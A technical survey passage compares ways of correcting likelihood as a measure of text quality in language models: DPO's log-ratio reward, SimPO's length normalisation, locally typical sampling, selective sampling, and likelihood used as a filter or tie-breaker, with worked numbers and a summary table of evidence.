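Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a similar comparison as a reward, the log ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a constant β. Training raises the chosen response's ratio above the rejected one's in each pair, but the model may still be more likely to write the rejected response. For example, if the chosen response's log-likelihood rises from −60 to −50 and the rejected one's falls from −20 to −25, the chosen response has the higher ratio, but the model is still about 70 billion times as likely to write the rejected one.

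The ratio also depends heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained it on replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement, with agreement always preferred. It ranked the original replies perfectly but was right on only about 2% of paraphrases, while an ordinary reward model got them all right. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because they compete for the same probability. In a more realistic test, they trained both kinds of reward on general chat and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

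| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The log ratio did better on the unfamiliar subjects, so it isn't always a worse reward. Removing the reference model did not eliminate the gap on familiar subjects, which suggests that the problem comes from basing a reward on token probabilities at all.

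Length also affects the ratio because, as *SteadyThought* (2026) points out, the ratio adds up contributions from every token. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.1, a 300-token response gains ten times as much as a 30-token one. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model, scores responses by per-token log-likelihood, (β/T) log π(y | x), and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the per-token score brings the reward closer to the average log-likelihood that guides generation.

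Removing the division by length hurt results in *SimPO* more than any other change. The model then gave longer responses higher likelihoods and tended to write more. Total likelihood usually favors shorter responses, but the bias probably reversed here because a long chosen response can beat a short rejected one on the total only if its tokens become very likely. *SimPER* (2025) also did worse on most tests without the division. However, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat the baselines without dividing by length, so the division isn't essential to every method.

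### Aiming for the middle

If the most likely text is dull and the least likely is nonsense, a simple remedy is to aim between them. Locally typical sampling does this one token at a time. It ranks tokens by how close their negative log-probability is to the entropy of the next-token distribution, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and samples from them.

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.09. The second token's negative log probability is the closest to this, at 1.61, while the most likely token's is 0.51. The method would keep only the second token with a share of 20%, and all four with a share of 95%.

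Li, Holtzman and colleagues tested typical sampling at a setting of 95%, and raters judging coherence chose contrastive decoding 6.4 times as often. Typical sampling produced varied text that drifted off topic. At that setting, it can never exclude a token with a probability above 5%. The result is therefore evidence against typical sampling as people used it, but it hardly tests the idea of avoiding very likely tokens.

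Selective sampling applies the idea to whole responses. Zhang and colleagues, who named the likelihood trap in 2020, designed it to take advantage of their rating curve:

1. The model writes a response by unrestricted sampling.
2. The method discards the response if its log-likelihood is above −58.09, where ratings began to fall.
3. Otherwise it keeps the response with a probability that rises with likelihood. At a temperature of 0.5, it always keeps a response exactly at the cutoff, but keeps one whose log-likelihood is 5 lower less than 1% of the time.

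The method samples from a power distribution with the most likely text cut off. The cutoff removed very little text, and most of the remaining text should have had close to the best-rated likelihood. Yet raters consistently preferred text from nucleus, top-k and temperature sampling. The best cutoff varies by prompt, and the rating curve describes only averages, so text with the right likelihood won't necessarily be rated highly.

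### Using likelihood as a filter or tie-breaker

A filter uses likelihood only to reject text, and another score ranks what remains. In the example with three replies, rejecting anything with a log-likelihood below −20 removes the gibberish, and full subtraction then ranks the specific reply first. Contrastive decoding filters and ranks candidates in the same way for each token.

Filters can also reject good text. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the one-tenth rule excludes every token below 0.05, including some of the unexpected content words that people use. A minimum probability doesn't prevent loops, because the tokens in a loop are very likely. And if all the candidates are selected by likelihood, there may be no good ones to pick with the better score, as with the film dialogue.

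The second score should come from evidence outside the model's own probabilities, such as test results for code or human ratings. A model judge is a weaker check and needs its own safeguards. Ichinose and colleagues had a judge choose the best of five ordinary responses to each prompt, then trained student models on the chosen responses. This raised the students' average win rate by only 1.1 points.

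One correction uses likelihood only to break ties between responses that a separate quality check rates equally. Adding log-likelihood to the quality score can override the check, even with a small weight. If two responses differ by 50 in log-likelihood, a weight of 0.1 gives the likelier one a five-point advantage, enough to beat a response that the check rated four points higher. A strict tie-breaker avoids this, though it still favours conventional wording among tied responses. Evidence for combining signals comes mainly from weighted rewards, such as Ghimire and colleagues' mix of self-certainty and a process reward model, so the value of strict tie-breaking is less certain.

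| Correction | Fault it addresses | Fault that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length | Short or empty text scores best | Loops and long, easy passages score well | Essential in *SimPO*, but biased towards long steps in Wang and colleagues' test |
| Subtracting the likelihood without the prompt | Stock replies score best | Gibberish can win, and the best λ varies | More varied replies and a slight human preference in Li, Galley and colleagues' tests |
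| Subtracting a weaker model's likelihood | Loops and vague text | Needs a filter and a real gap between the models | Raters preferred it for text, but Bendre and colleagues found little effect on errors about images |
| Log ratio to a reference model | Wording that was already common gets credit | Depends on exact wording and on length | Less accurate than an ordinary reward model on familiar subjects, but better on new ones, in Razin and colleagues' tests |
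| Locally typical sampling | Tokens that are too predictable or too surprising | Text drifts off topic | Lost clearly to contrastive decoding on coherence |
| Selective sampling | Loops at the top of the likelihood range | Poor text with a middling likelihood | Rated below simpler sampling methods by Zhang and colleagues' raters |
| Likelihood as a filter | Gibberish | Loops pass, while some good rare words don't | Explained most of the gains in Bendre and colleagues' caption tests |
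| Likelihood as a tie-breaker | Likelihood overrides better evidence | Conventional wording wins ties | Mostly indirect, from combined rewards |
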